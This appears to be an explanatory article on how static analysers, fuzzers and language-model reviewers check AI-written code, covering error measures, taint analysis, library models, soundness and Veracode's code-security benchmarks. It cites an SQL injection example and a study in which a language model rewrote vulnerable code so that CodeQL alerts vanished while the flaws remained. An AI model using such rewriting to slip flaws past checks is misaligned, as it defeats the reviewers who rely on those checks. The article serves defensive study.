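# Static analysers and fuzzers as checks on code written or reviewed by language models

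## The code, the checkers and how a check is scored

Static analysers and fuzzers are programs that look for mistakes in other programs. A static analyser inspects code without running it and applies fixed rules that people wrote. A fuzzer runs the code on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Both are decades older than the large language models (LLMs) that now write much new software, and development teams use them to check what the models produce.

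The check usually happens at the pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone has to merge (accept) or send back. On GitHub, a site where developers host and review code, more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Models also review code, and GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, accounts for more than one in five reviews there, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

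People still sign off on most of this work, though many of them don't fully understand it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had a reason to look for a review problem. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change.

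Suppose that person is looking at this change, which a model wrote and a second model approved:

```python
def find_user(safe_id):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + safe_id)
```

The function joins the text it receives onto a database query. If the text comes from a web form, a visitor can type `0 OR 1=1` and get back every user in the table, because the database treats the extra text as part of the query. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the query is written in. The usual fix is to pass the value to the database separately from the query, so that the database treats it as data. The name `safe_id` suggests that the value has already been made safe, but these two lines don't show whether it has.

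### Four kinds of checker

A **pattern scanner** matches hand-written rules against the text of the code or its syntax tree (the code broken down into its grammatical parts). It tracks the movement of data little or not at all. Bandit and Semgrep are common examples. *SAGA* (Marquer, Bianculli and Briand, 2026) describes how people write rules for them. A Bandit rule is a small Python file that lists the kinds of syntax to inspect and the patterns to report, and a Semgrep rule is a file of code patterns. A rule against queries built by joining strings would flag `find_user`, even if `safe_id` could only be a constant typed in by the programmer.

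A deeper static analyser first works out how data and control flow through the program. GitHub's CodeQL, for instance, builds a model of the code and queries it for vulnerability patterns (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*). For `find_user`, such an analyser would use taint analysis to search for a path from a web request to the query, and would raise an alert only if it found one.

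A fuzzer needs a running program. An input with a stray quotation mark would make the database return an error here, and the fuzzer could record the error with the input that caused it. Its weakness is coverage, because it produces no evidence about `find_user` if it never reaches that function. Slides from AppSec USA (2011), a security conference, contrast static tools, which analyse all parts of the software, with testing from outside, which examines only the code paths that the tests exercise.

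An LLM reviewer is a language model asked to find security flaws, either alone or as an agent with tools. The scanner in GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* is one example already in use. It applies specialised prompts to the changed code, can search the rest of the repository for context, and covers languages such as PHP that CodeQL does not. GitHub treats its findings as advisory, so they cannot block a merge.

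These checkers already work in combination. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced that the agent would run CodeQL on the code it had just written and try to fix any problems before finishing the pull request.

### Non-learned and deterministic

Pattern scanners, deeper static analysers and ordinary fuzzers are non-learned. They follow rules and procedures that people wrote and are not trained on examples. Most static analysers are also deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output if the tool's version and settings stay the same. A fuzzer, though non-learned, usually picks its inputs at random, so two runs can find different crashes unless the operator fixes the random seed. An LLM reviewer is learned, and two reviews of the same file can differ because most systems sample the model's answer.

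GitHub uses both approaches to search for secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that developers have left in their code. Rules catch keys that have a fixed format, and a model searches for unstructured secrets, which "deterministic pattern matching cannot find".

A deterministic analyser repeats its mistakes. If it has no rule that recognises a team's own function for cleaning text before it reaches the database, it will raise a false alert on every query behind that function, in every scan. If no rule lists the team's web framework as a place where untrusted data comes in, it will miss a real injection flaw in every scan. Repeating a clean scan on unchanged code therefore adds no evidence that the code is safe. However, the team can trace a mistake to the rule behind it and correct it once for all later scans. An attacker who finds the gap before the team does can also rely on the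 analyser continuing to miss the flaw.

### Flaws, alerts and the two kinds of error

A flaw is a mistake in code that could let someone make the program do harm. Security engineers sort flaws by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list that the research organisation MITRE created in 2006. It has since grown to nearly 1,000 entries, according to Fasold. For example, SQL injection is CWE-89, and writing past the end of a block of memory is CWE-787. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a specific vulnerability in a product gets a CVE number once it is public.

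*Source Code Security Analysis*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines a source code security analyser as a tool that examines source code to detect and report weaknesses that can lead to vulnerabilities. Each report is called an alert. An alert is a true positive (TP) if it flags a real flaw and a false positive (FP) if it flags sound code. Sound code with no alert is a true negative (TN), and a flaw with no alert is a false negative (FN), which is the dangerous case.

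False positives often come from missing information. OWASP's *Static Code Analysis* gives the example of an application that passes data through a closed-source component. Without the component's source code, the tool cannot trace the data through it and may report a problem that does not exist. The general problem is also undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given flaw, so a designer who wants fewer false positives will often have to accept more missed flaws, and vice versa.

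From the four counts come the measures that studies of checkers report:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alerts that are real flaws |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Share of alerts that are wrong: one minus precision |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real flaws that the checker reports |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of sound code that the checker flags |
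| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | One score that is high only if precision and recall both are |

Vendors and researchers sometimes confuse the false discovery rate with the false-positive rate. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are false. The false-positive rate is the share of sound code that gets an alert, and most sound code never gets one. F1 gives a missed flaw and a false alert the same weight, which few teams would do.

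The definition of a hit can also change a score a lot. Marquer and colleagues tested several analysers on 108 known vulnerabilities in Python packages. They treated the code just before each repair as flawed and the code just after it as secure, and marked the flawed lines by hand. When they required an alert on the exact line, Bandit's recall was about 12%. When they accepted alerts anywhere in the flawed code, up to the number of marked lines, the same alerts gave a recall of about 60%. The looser rule can count an unrelated alert as a hit, while the strict rule counts a correct report as a miss if it is a few lines away.

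### Why rare flaws make for poor precision

If a checker with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 scans 1,000 functions, 10 of which are flawed, it will find 8 of the flawed functions and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 sound ones. Only 8 of its 107 alerts are real, so its precision is about 7.5%.

Now run the same checker on a benchmark of 1,000 functions of which half are flawed:

| | 10 of 1,000 flawed | 500 of 1,000 flawed |
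|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 8 | 400 |
| False alerts | 99 | 50 |
| Missed flaws | 2 | 100 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 88.9% |
| False discovery rate | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 85.0% |

Nothing about the checker has changed between the columns. If *p* is the share of code that is flawed, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

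and when *p* is small, the sound code swamps the sum. The formula also shows where improvement pays. With 10 flaws in 1,000 functions, perfect recall would lift precision only to about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 would lift it to about 45%.

The table includes accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, to show how it can mislead. Accuracy is higher in the column where nine alerts in ten are wrong, and a checker that never raised an alert would score 99% there. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) calls accuracy the least suitable measure for this work. It recommends recall when only detecting flawed code matters, precision when the aim is to avoid flagging sound code, and F1 for an overall view.

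*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) tested learned models that predict whether a code change introduces a vulnerability, using the history of the Linux kernel and of FFmpeg, a video tool. With roughly equal numbers of dangerous and safe changes, the models did well. At realistic proportions, a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall fell by 89% to 98%. The drop is only partly arithmetic, because models trained on data with very few flaws also tend to learn to call everything safe. A fixed rule doesn't learn this tendency, but its precision still falls when flaws are rarer.

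The example assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the mix of code changes, but they may not. The sound half of a benchmark often consists of repaired versions of flawed code, which still look much like the originals. Ordinary code contains many functions that don't use a database or a file, and few rules would fire on them. A benchmark can therefore overstate the false-positive rate for a real project even while it overstates the precision. A team can estimate the precision on its own code by checking a random sample of alerts by hand.

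A checker with a precision of 7.5% can still be useful. A flagged function in the example is seven or eight times as likely to be flawed as one picked at random, and only 2 of the 893 functions without an alert are flawed, about 1 in 450. But someone has to read the alerts. At a quarter of an hour each, the 107 alerts take nearly 27 hours to read and yield 8 flaws. The time people need to check findings also limits LLM reviewers. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning with the company's models, of which people had been able to check about 6,000. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

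### Surface cues and the renaming test

Precision and recall measure how often a checker is right, but not what its verdicts depend on. For example, a reviewer might approve `find_user` because of the word "safe". A surface cue is a feature, such as a name, a comment or an author label, that can sway a verdict without changing what the code does.

Names are the easiest cue to test. An identifier is a name the programmer chose for a variable, function or class. Consistent renaming changes it everywhere it occurs, so the program behaves as before. If `v1` replaces `safe_id` in both places, `find_user` runs exactly as it did and has the same vulnerability. Some names can't be changed this way. `execute` belongs to the database library, so renaming it only in this file would break the call. Programs can also look up a function by its name at run time, and careless renaming then changes the program's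 behaviour and invalidates the test.

A verdict about what code does should not change when its names are changed consistently, though a verdict on readability may well change, and should. If a checker reports a function as flawed under one name and passes it under another, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing whether the code is flawed, which is useful because reliable labels are scarce. When the label is known, it still applies after renaming. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) relies on this when it gives functions and their parameters random names and keeps each function's original label as flawed or fixed.

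Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a checker that calls every function safe never changes its verdict and so always passes. An LLM reviewer's verdict may also flip between two runs on identical code, so a tester has to measure that variation before attributing a flip to the new name.

Renaming tests also differ in severity. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for automatic program repair, changes only one identifier per program, to a name proposed by an LLM. *LLMxCPG* (2025) replaces all of a function's parameters with random tokens. A name that contradicts the code, as `safe_id` arguably does already, is a harsher test still, because a reviewer could ignore a random token and still be misled by a plausible but false name.

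A good reviewer uses names but doesn't let them outweigh the code itself. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes the meanings of identifiers as predictive signals that are useful but not guaranteed to be correct. In well-kept code, a variable called `password` generally does hold a password, and a reviewer that uses this will find things faster.

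## How a static analyser reaches its verdict

Whether `find_user` is dangerous depends on who calls it. Here it is again inside a small web application that uses Flask, a Python web framework:

```
 1  import sqlite3
 2  from flask import Flask, request
 3
 4  app = Flask(__name__)
 5  db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db", check_same_thread=False).cursor()
 6
 7  def find_user(safe_id):
 8      return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + safe_id)
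 9
10  @app.route("/user")
11  def show_user():
12      raw = request.args.get("id")
13      wanted = raw.strip()
14      return {"users": find_user(wanted).fetchall()}
```

Line 12 takes the value `id` from the web address, line 13 trims the spaces around it, and line 14 passes it to `find_user`, which joins it onto the query. A visitor who opens `/user?id=0 OR 1=1` gets the whole table. The repair changes only line 8:

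```python
return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (safe_id,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the value. A useful checker should flag the original line but not the repaired one.

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps most static analysers follow. The analyser converts the source files into an intermediate form, searches that form for violations of its rules, and reports them as warnings. Families of tools differ mainly in the intermediate form, which limits what their rules can refer to.

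### Matching text

The crudest form of a program that an analyser can examine is its text. Flawfinder, a scanner for C and C++, has a built-in list of functions with well-known problems, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space provided. It reports uses of these functions, sorted by risk. Flawfinder doesn't cover Python, but a plain text search for `execute(` checks the handler in much the same way.

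That search correctly reports line 8, but it still reports line 8 after the repair, because the repaired line also calls `execute`. The team gets a list of its database calls, and a person has to sort the dangerous ones from the rest.

Text matching works much better when the function itself is unsafe. The C function `gets` reads input of any length into a fixed-size buffer, so no call to it on untrusted input is safe, and a rule that matches its name will rarely be wrong. Text matching is less suited to SQL injection, because nearly every web application has to run queries.

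The method needs only the code's text. It runs in seconds and works on fragments and files with syntax errors, which can matter when somebody pastes half a function from a model's answer.

### Rules on the syntax tree

Bandit parses each Python file into a syntax tree and runs its rules on the nodes of that tree. Line 8 becomes something like this:

```
Return
  Call
    function: db.execute
    argument: Add
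      text: "SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = "
      name: safe_id
```

Bandit's rule *B608* flags strings that resemble SQL statements and are part of a string-building operation, such as joining with `+`, filling in with `%` or `format`, or using Python's f-strings. A match on its own produces a low-confidence alert. According to Bandit's source code, the rule then checks the call that encloses the string in the syntax tree and raises the confidence to medium if the called function is named `execute` or `executemany`.

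On line 8, the string resembles SQL, its parent node is an addition, and the addition is inside a call to `execute`, so Bandit would report a possible SQL injection (CWE-89) with medium confidence. On the repaired line, the string's parent is the call itself. That line doesn't build a string, so there is no alert. The tree rule therefore passes a test that the text search failed.

Semgrep's basic rules also match the tree, but the rule's author writes the pattern as a piece of code with gaps in it:

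```yaml
rules:
  - id: query-built-by-joining
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: This query joins a value onto SQL text
    pattern: $DB.execute("..." + $X)
```

`$DB` and `$X` stand for any expression and `"..."` for any string, so the pattern matches line 8 whatever the programmer called the variables (a later section examines how far static analysers actually ignore names). If the programmer split the line into `query = "SELECT ..." + safe_id` followed by `db.execute(query)`, the pattern would no longer match, and a second one would be needed. B608 would still flag the first of the two lines, at low confidence.

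Both tools match the shape of the code and ignore everything else. They would flag line 8 even if the only caller of `find_user` were a maintenance script that passes the constant `"7"`. If the programmer collected the pieces of the query in a list and joined them with `" ".join(parts)`, B608 would not report a real injection, because that is not one of the string-building forms it lists.

Tree rules need code that parses, so Bandit skips any file with a syntax error. They don't need a build or access to the rest of the project, and a scan usually takes seconds, or a few minutes for a big code base. They suit flaws that are visible in a single expression, such as a query built from pieces, a password typed into the code, or a call that switches off certificate checks.

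In GitHub's *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user reported a bug in CodeQL, which analyses code more deeply than Bandit. Bandit had flagged a function that puts a contract name into an SQL string, and CodeQL hadn't. A CodeQL maintainer replied that the posted code only creates a string and returns it, which CodeQL counts as completely safe. It raises an alert only if user-controlled data goes into the string and the string then reaches code that executes it. The maintainer added that CodeQL had no description of DataFrames, the tables of the Python library Pandas, which would be enough to explain a miss. The posted snippets don't show where the contract name comes from, so we can't tell from them which tool was wrong.

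### Taint analysis

CodeQL requires a source, a path and a sink, which together define a finding in taint analysis. The intermediate form is a data-flow graph. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains that the graph's nodes are the program elements that carry values at run time, and that an edge from one node to another means data may flow that way. An `if` statement appears in the syntax tree but not in this graph, because it carries no value.

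Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. After `y = x + 1`, `y` no longer holds the value of `x`, so the analysis stops following it. Taint tracking adds edges for such steps, because an attacker who controls `x` also influences `y`. The analysis needs these edges to get past the `+` on line 8.

With the graph in place, the algorithm is a search:

```
tainted  = every source
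to_visit = every source
while to_visit is not empty:
    take a node n out of to_visit
    for each edge from n to a node m:
        if m is a sanitiser, or m is already in tainted:
            skip m
        else:
            add m to tainted and to to_visit
            record that m got its taint from n
for each sink in tainted:
    report it, with the recorded path back to its source
```

No node enters the list twice, so the search always ends. On the handler it goes like this:

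| Line | Step | Newly tainted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | `request.args` is a source, because a visitor controls it | `request.args` |
| 12 | `get` returns something taken from it | `raw` |
| 13 | `strip` returns text derived from `raw` | `wanted` |
| 14 to 7 | the call passes its argument to the parameter | `safe_id` |
| 8 | `+` builds new text from `safe_id` | the query text |
| 8 | the query text is the first argument of `execute`, a sink | alert |

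The alert includes the whole path, so a reviewer can check it step by step. If the maintenance script is the only caller, no source leads to line 8, so the analyser raises no alert. The repair also removes the alert, because the tainted value then reaches `execute` as the second argument, and only the first argument is a sink.

In CodeQL, a rule's author fills in this scheme by writing small definitions. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* lists four: where data may flow from, where it may flow to, what stops it, and any extra steps it can take. CodeQL has ready-made groups for the first two, such as all remote network input and all operations that execute SQL. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* shows the finished rule for this flaw, with a severity of 8.8 and a precision grade of "high", for which GitHub gives no measured percentage.

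Real engines refine the search by tracking which call brought the taint into a function. Suppose `show_user` and an internal report both call a helper `tidy(text)`, the first with a visitor's text and the second with a constant. The basic algorithm would let taint enter `tidy` from `show_user` and return to the report, which cannot happen in any run of the program. Matching returns to calls removes that false alert but requires more computation.

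#### Within one function or across many

The path in the table crosses from `show_user` into `find_user`. An analyser that works on one function at a time can't follow it, because the source is in one function and the sink is in the other.

Semgrep, a common tool, has this limit in its free Community Edition, where taint rules track data only within a single function. According to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, tracking across functions or files requires the paid Pro version, and Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core for tracking across files. A rule author with only the free version can declare every function parameter a source. That would catch line 8, but it would also flag every helper that puts a parameter into a query, whoever calls it, which is close to what Bandit already does.

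The limit matters because many flaws cross function boundaries. Facebook's engineers report in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) that, among the 2017 bug fixes they examined, over half of those for null dereferences (using a reference that points to nothing), data races and security issues concerned bugs whose path ran through more than one function. Analysing code across functions takes more time and memory. GitHub warns that it is also less precise, and therefore advises rule authors to choose narrower sources and sinks.

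#### Sanitisers

*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) describes two ways to model a sanitiser. It can be a node where tracking stops, such as the result of a cleaning function, or a guard, which is a check that stops tracking only on the branch where the check succeeds. If `show_user` began with `if not raw.isdigit(): return "bad id"`, the rest of the function would be safe, but an analyser would still raise the alert unless it had a rule for that guard.

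Listing something as a sanitiser means judging that it prevents one particular kind of flaw. A function that escapes quotation marks may protect an SQL query that puts the value in quotes, but it doesn't protect line 8, where the value is unquoted and the attack `0 OR 1=1` contains no quotation marks. If a rule treated the function as a sanitiser everywhere, the analyser would miss this injection. Each of CodeQL's security queries therefore declares its own sanitisers, although they all use the same search engine.

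### Library models

The trail passes through `get` on line 12 and `strip` on line 13, neither of which is defined in the application's own code. For such calls, an analyser relies on library models, which are hand-written notes on what each call does with the data it receives. It could in principle analyse Python and Flask as well, but their code may be unavailable, written in another language, or too large.

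GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* shows what such notes look like. This one says that the first argument of Java's `Statement.execute` is an SQL injection sink:

```
["java.sql", "Statement", True, "execute", "(String)", "", "Argument[0]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The first five entries identify the method, including whether the row applies to versions of it in subclasses. `Argument[0]` marks the first argument, counting from zero, as the dangerous position, and `manual` records that a person wrote the row. Sources have the same kind of row. Summary rows describe calls that pass data along. Java's `concat`, which joins two strings, needs a summary row for each string because taint in either ends up in the result. Neutral rows cover methods that nothing flows through, such as the one that returns the current time.

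If a call has no summary, CodeQL carries no taint through it. Suppose line 13 used a function from a small package, `wanted = texttools.tidy(raw)`, and nobody had written a model for `texttools`. The search would stop at the call because no edge leads out of it, and CodeQL would treat `wanted` and anything computed from it as untainted. The scan would report nothing, even though the program would be as vulnerable as before.

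Hurlin (2025), in *Getting started with CodeQL, GitHub's declarative static analyzer for security*, wrote a Flask handler that passes a form field to `sarge.run`, a function from a little-used Python library that executes text as an operating-system command. Anyone who could reach the page could run commands on the server. CodeQL's standard Python queries produced only one alert, about an unused variable. `sarge` passes the text to `subprocess.Popen`, which is a sink, but CodeQL doesn't inspect the code of dependencies. Without changing the application, Hurlin then wrote a query that named the first argument of `sarge.run` as a sink, and CodeQL reported the full path from the web request.

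Semgrep, by contrast, treats any call whose definition it can't examine as passing taint from its arguments to its result, according to its *Advanced taint analysis techniques*. It would therefore keep tracking taint through `texttools.tidy` in line 13. It would also track taint through `str(int(raw))`, which lets only whole numbers through, unless the rule listed that conversion as a sanitiser. Semgrep's documentation warns that this default can produce a lot of noise, and an option switches it off. Neither default is right in general, because wherever the models have gaps, dropping taint misses real flaws and passing it on raises false alerts. A difference between two tools' alert counts may reflect little more than this setting.

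Semgrep's default also misses some tainted data, because it covers only what a call returns, and data can leave a call in other ways. If the handler adds `raw` to a set and later takes an element out, someone has to write a rule that marks the set as tainted after `add`. Semgrep tracks taint per variable, not per object in memory, so it can also lose data that goes into an object under one variable name and comes out under another.

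An analyser's model of a function can also be partly right. CodeQL's command-injection query for JavaScript recognises `join`, which combines a list into a string, only when the separator is a single space, and its query for file paths recognises it only when the separator is empty. Cui and colleagues studied 350 errors, most of them false alerts, that the developers of three Java analysers had confirmed and fixed. They traced 28.9% to gaps of this general type, where the analyser didn't handle a language feature or library. Language features such as lambda expressions accounted for nearly three quarters of those.

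The list of sources can also have gaps, some of them deliberate. By default, CodeQL treats only data from the network as untrusted. Hurlin gives the usual reason, that an attacker who can alter local files or type into the terminal has already compromised the system. This reasoning is weaker for databases, which CodeQL also counts as local. If one handler stores a visitor's text in a table and another reads it back and joins it onto a query, the visitor can attack the query through the stored text, but the default settings don't treat that text as untrusted when it is read back. A team can switch those sources on, but CodeQL will then raise more alerts.

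### Tracking possible values and memory

Line 13 contains a mistake that crashes the handler if a visitor leaves `id` out of the address. In that case `get` returns `None`, Python's marker for "no value", which has no `strip` method. Taint analysis cannot express this mistake because it has nothing to do with untrusted text. Finding it requires knowing which values `raw` can have, which the deepest family of static analysers computes.

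Such an analyser would record that `raw` is either `None` or a string. It would then check line 13 against both possibilities and report that the line fails when `raw` is `None`. If a test before line 13 ruled out `None`, only strings would remain and the alert would go away.

Infer, Facebook's open-source analyser, finds mistakes of this kind in languages such as Java, C and C++. It works out a specification for each function, meaning what has to hold before a call and what may hold after it, and uses that specification wherever the function is called rather than running through the whole program each time. In OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, Infer found that a function could return a null pointer and that the code two lines further on used the result without checking it. The null came from several calls down, and Infer's explanation had 61 steps.

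Eva, a component of the open-source C platform Frama-C, uses abstract interpretation, which means running the program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. For each variable at each point in the program, Eva computes a set that includes every value the variable can take and may include some that it can't. In the manual's example, Eva warns about a division whenever the divisor's set contains zero, so if there is no warning, the divisor can't be zero when the program runs.

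False alerts come from values that the analyser treats as possible but the program never produces. For example, if a variable can only be −1 or 1 and the analyser stores just the lowest and highest values, the resulting range includes zero. The analyser then warns about division by that variable, even though the variable is never zero. A more precise description of the possible values would remove the alert but take more time and memory.

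Neither tool would report the injection in the handler. Eva analyses C, and the release notes for Infer 1.3.0 announce support for Python, but mainly for one error, asynchronous calls whose result the program never waits for. The same idea would still work on the handler, though. An analyser that tracked possible strings would find that the query on line 8 can be the fixed text followed by anything. If line 13 were `wanted = str(int(raw))`, it would find that only a whole number can follow the fixed text, and could clear the query even if nobody had listed `int` as a sanitiser.

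These tools take more work to use. Infer has to build the code before it can analyse it. Frama-C needs a lot of information about the code and the machine it will run on to give its best results, according to Frama-C's *github-action-eva-sarif*, which is aimed at people who already know the platform. But these tools can check for flaws that the other families can't, such as reading past the end of an array, dividing by zero, using memory after freeing it, or letting two threads change the same data at once.

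### Soundness and what it costs

An analyser is sound for a kind of flaw if it reports every flaw of that kind in the code it analyses. If a sound analyser raises no alert, the code is free of that kind of flaw. Eva is designed to be sound for undefined behaviour, which means operations for which the C language defines no result, such as dividing by zero or using a dangling pointer. The guarantee covers only those errors, so a C program with a clean result from Eva can still put a visitor's text straight into a database query.

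Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL are not sound for SQL injection, and the handler shows why making them sound would be hard. In the version with the unmodelled call `texttools.tidy(raw)`, a sound analyser would have to treat the result as tainted, as Semgrep does. It would also have to allow for `tidy` storing the text where any later code could read it, and for `tidy` replacing `db.execute` with another function, which Python permits. Python programs can also use a string that exists only at run time to choose which function to call, in which case the analyser would have to consider every function the string might name. After a few such calls, it would treat most of the program as tainted and so flag most queries.

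No procedure can decide every case correctly, so a sound tool, which misses none of the flaws it checks for, has to raise some false alerts. When flaws are rare, the false alerts far outnumber the true ones, and tool makers have mostly decided that developers would stop reading them. Cao and colleagues describe the reliance on library models as a deliberate trade of soundness for precision and scale.

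Facebook's engineers were building a tool to prove that Java code has no data races, where two threads access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. The tool was about a year from launch when the Android team asked for help with converting hundreds of classes to run in parallel. Working to a deadline, the engineers gave up on proving that races were absent. They showed instead that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of their analyser reports only real races. This result gives developers reason to trust the tool's alerts, but code that triggers none may still contain races.

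When an analyser gives up soundness, a clean scan is only weak evidence that the code is safe, because a vulnerable path may run through something the tool doesn't model. For the same reason, a vanished alert doesn't necessarily mean that the flaw has been fixed. Cao and colleagues had a language model rewrite vulnerable JavaScript functions in the style of routine maintenance, and a good share of CodeQL's alerts disappeared although the flaws were still there.

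### What to run on each change, and what to run at night

| | Text matching | Syntax-tree rules | Taint analysis | Values and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Flawfinder | Bandit, Semgrep's basic rules | CodeQL, Semgrep Pro | Infer, Frama-C's Eva |
| Line 8 as written | Alert | Alert | Alert, with the path from line 12 | Not covered in Python |
| Line 8 repaired | False alert | No alert | No alert | Not covered in Python |
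| Line 8, constants only | False alert | False alert | No alert | Not covered in Python |
| Needs | Text, a list of functions | Code that parses, patterns | Code that parses, for some languages a build; sources, sinks, sanitisers, library models | Usually a build; for Eva, details of the target machine |
| Usual running time | Seconds | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to an hour or more | Minutes for a change, an hour or more for a whole program |
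| Flaws it can express | Calls to risky functions | Unsafe ways of writing an expression | Untrusted data reaching a dangerous operation | Null references, memory errors, division by zero, data races |

How long an analysis takes depends on the size of the code and on how much engineering has gone into the tool. Facebook's rough figures from 2019 show what a large company could do. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to check a change, and could take more than an hour for a whole app. Zoncolan, the company's taint analyser, analysed 100 million lines of server code in less than half an hour.

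An analyser's speed matters because it determines when developers get its alerts. Facebook first ran Infer nightly over its whole Android code base. The team picked out 20 to 30 issues by hand and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them, even though the team thought it had got false alerts below 20%. When the team ran the same analysis on each change and posted the results as comments during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues. They explained that fixing older code meant interrupting their current work, and that nightly alerts often went to someone who had no connection with the code. The difference is large, though it comes from one company's experience with human programmers.

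Any analysis that can finish within about 15 or 20 minutes should run on each code change. Syntax-tree rules always finish in time and need no build. They catch the common case in which a model writes a query by joining strings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* recommends showing only new alerts, to keep review comments relevant. Infer matches alerts by type and message, not line number, so moving code doesn't make an old alert appear new.

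But that combination can miss the vulnerability in the handler. Suppose `find_user` has been in the project for a year, in its own file, called only with constants. Bandit flagged it once, and someone correctly dismissed the alert. Today a coding agent adds `show_user` in a different file. Bandit reports nothing in the new file because it contains no SQL, and nobody sees the alert on line 8 because it is old. The change that creates the vulnerability goes through without a comment. Only cross-file taint analysis would report it, because it tracks the path from the input to the query, and that path is new. A team whose web code takes input from strangers should therefore run cross-file taint analysis on each change if it can make the analysis fast enough, and accept a somewhat slower review.

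Nightly runs suit analyses that are too slow or too noisy for code review. These include whole-program taint analysis with files and databases added to the sources, a fresh scan of old code whenever someone writes a new rule or library model, and Eva for parts in C where a memory error would be serious enough to justify the setup. Facebook's failed experiment is a warning about who should get the results. A nightly scan needs someone to do the job that security engineers at Facebook did for Zoncolan's whole-program results. They examined the results and opened a task for the product team when an issue was important enough.

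## Scanning LLM-written code and reading the result

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reports that language models introduced a detectable flaw in about 44% of coding tasks. It is part of a series that has covered more than 100 models. Veracode sells code scanners, which gives it an interest in a high figure. It
 tested the models' code with its own scanner, so the figure depends on what that scanner can detect.

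Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaw types. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what it should do. Either a safe or an unsafe version would work, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode tests the model without the tools and reviews that coding agents have in practice, so the results show what a model does by default.

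One of the four flaw types is SQL injection, the flaw in `find_user`. Weak cryptography means using an encryption method that attackers can break. Cross-site scripting (XSS) means putting untrusted text into a web page in a way that makes a visitor's browser run it as code. Log injection means writing untrusted text to a log without neutralising line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The share of tasks that models pass depends heavily on the type:

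| Flaw type | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The July column is from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October column is from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a developer's examination of Veracode's autumn results. Veracode attributes the split to models repeating safe patterns they have often seen but struggling to follow untrusted data through a program. That explanation fits log injection better than XSS because, as Vonk points out, the repair for XSS is almost always standard, such as using `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`.

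In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average pass rate had risen to 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored between 44% and 50%. Veracode calls 73% a record and gives the previous high as 68%, but it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier (Veracode, 2025), so the best score rose by one point. Anthropic's models improved much more, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50% in that earlier round.

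The 62% average is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. Vonk found that it matches the 18 models' scores, but that the four flaw types average only 50.4%. The two averages should agree if October's test had the same number of tasks for each flaw type, as the spring test did. Similarly, July's reported average was 56%, but coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Perhaps the breakdowns include older models that the headline average leaves out. Until Veracode explains the gap, readers can't tell whether the current failure rate on these tasks is nearer 38% or 50%. The set of models also grew from 11 to 18 between July and October, so part of the gain may come from adding stronger models.

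### CodeQL for half the flaw types, GPT-4o for the rest

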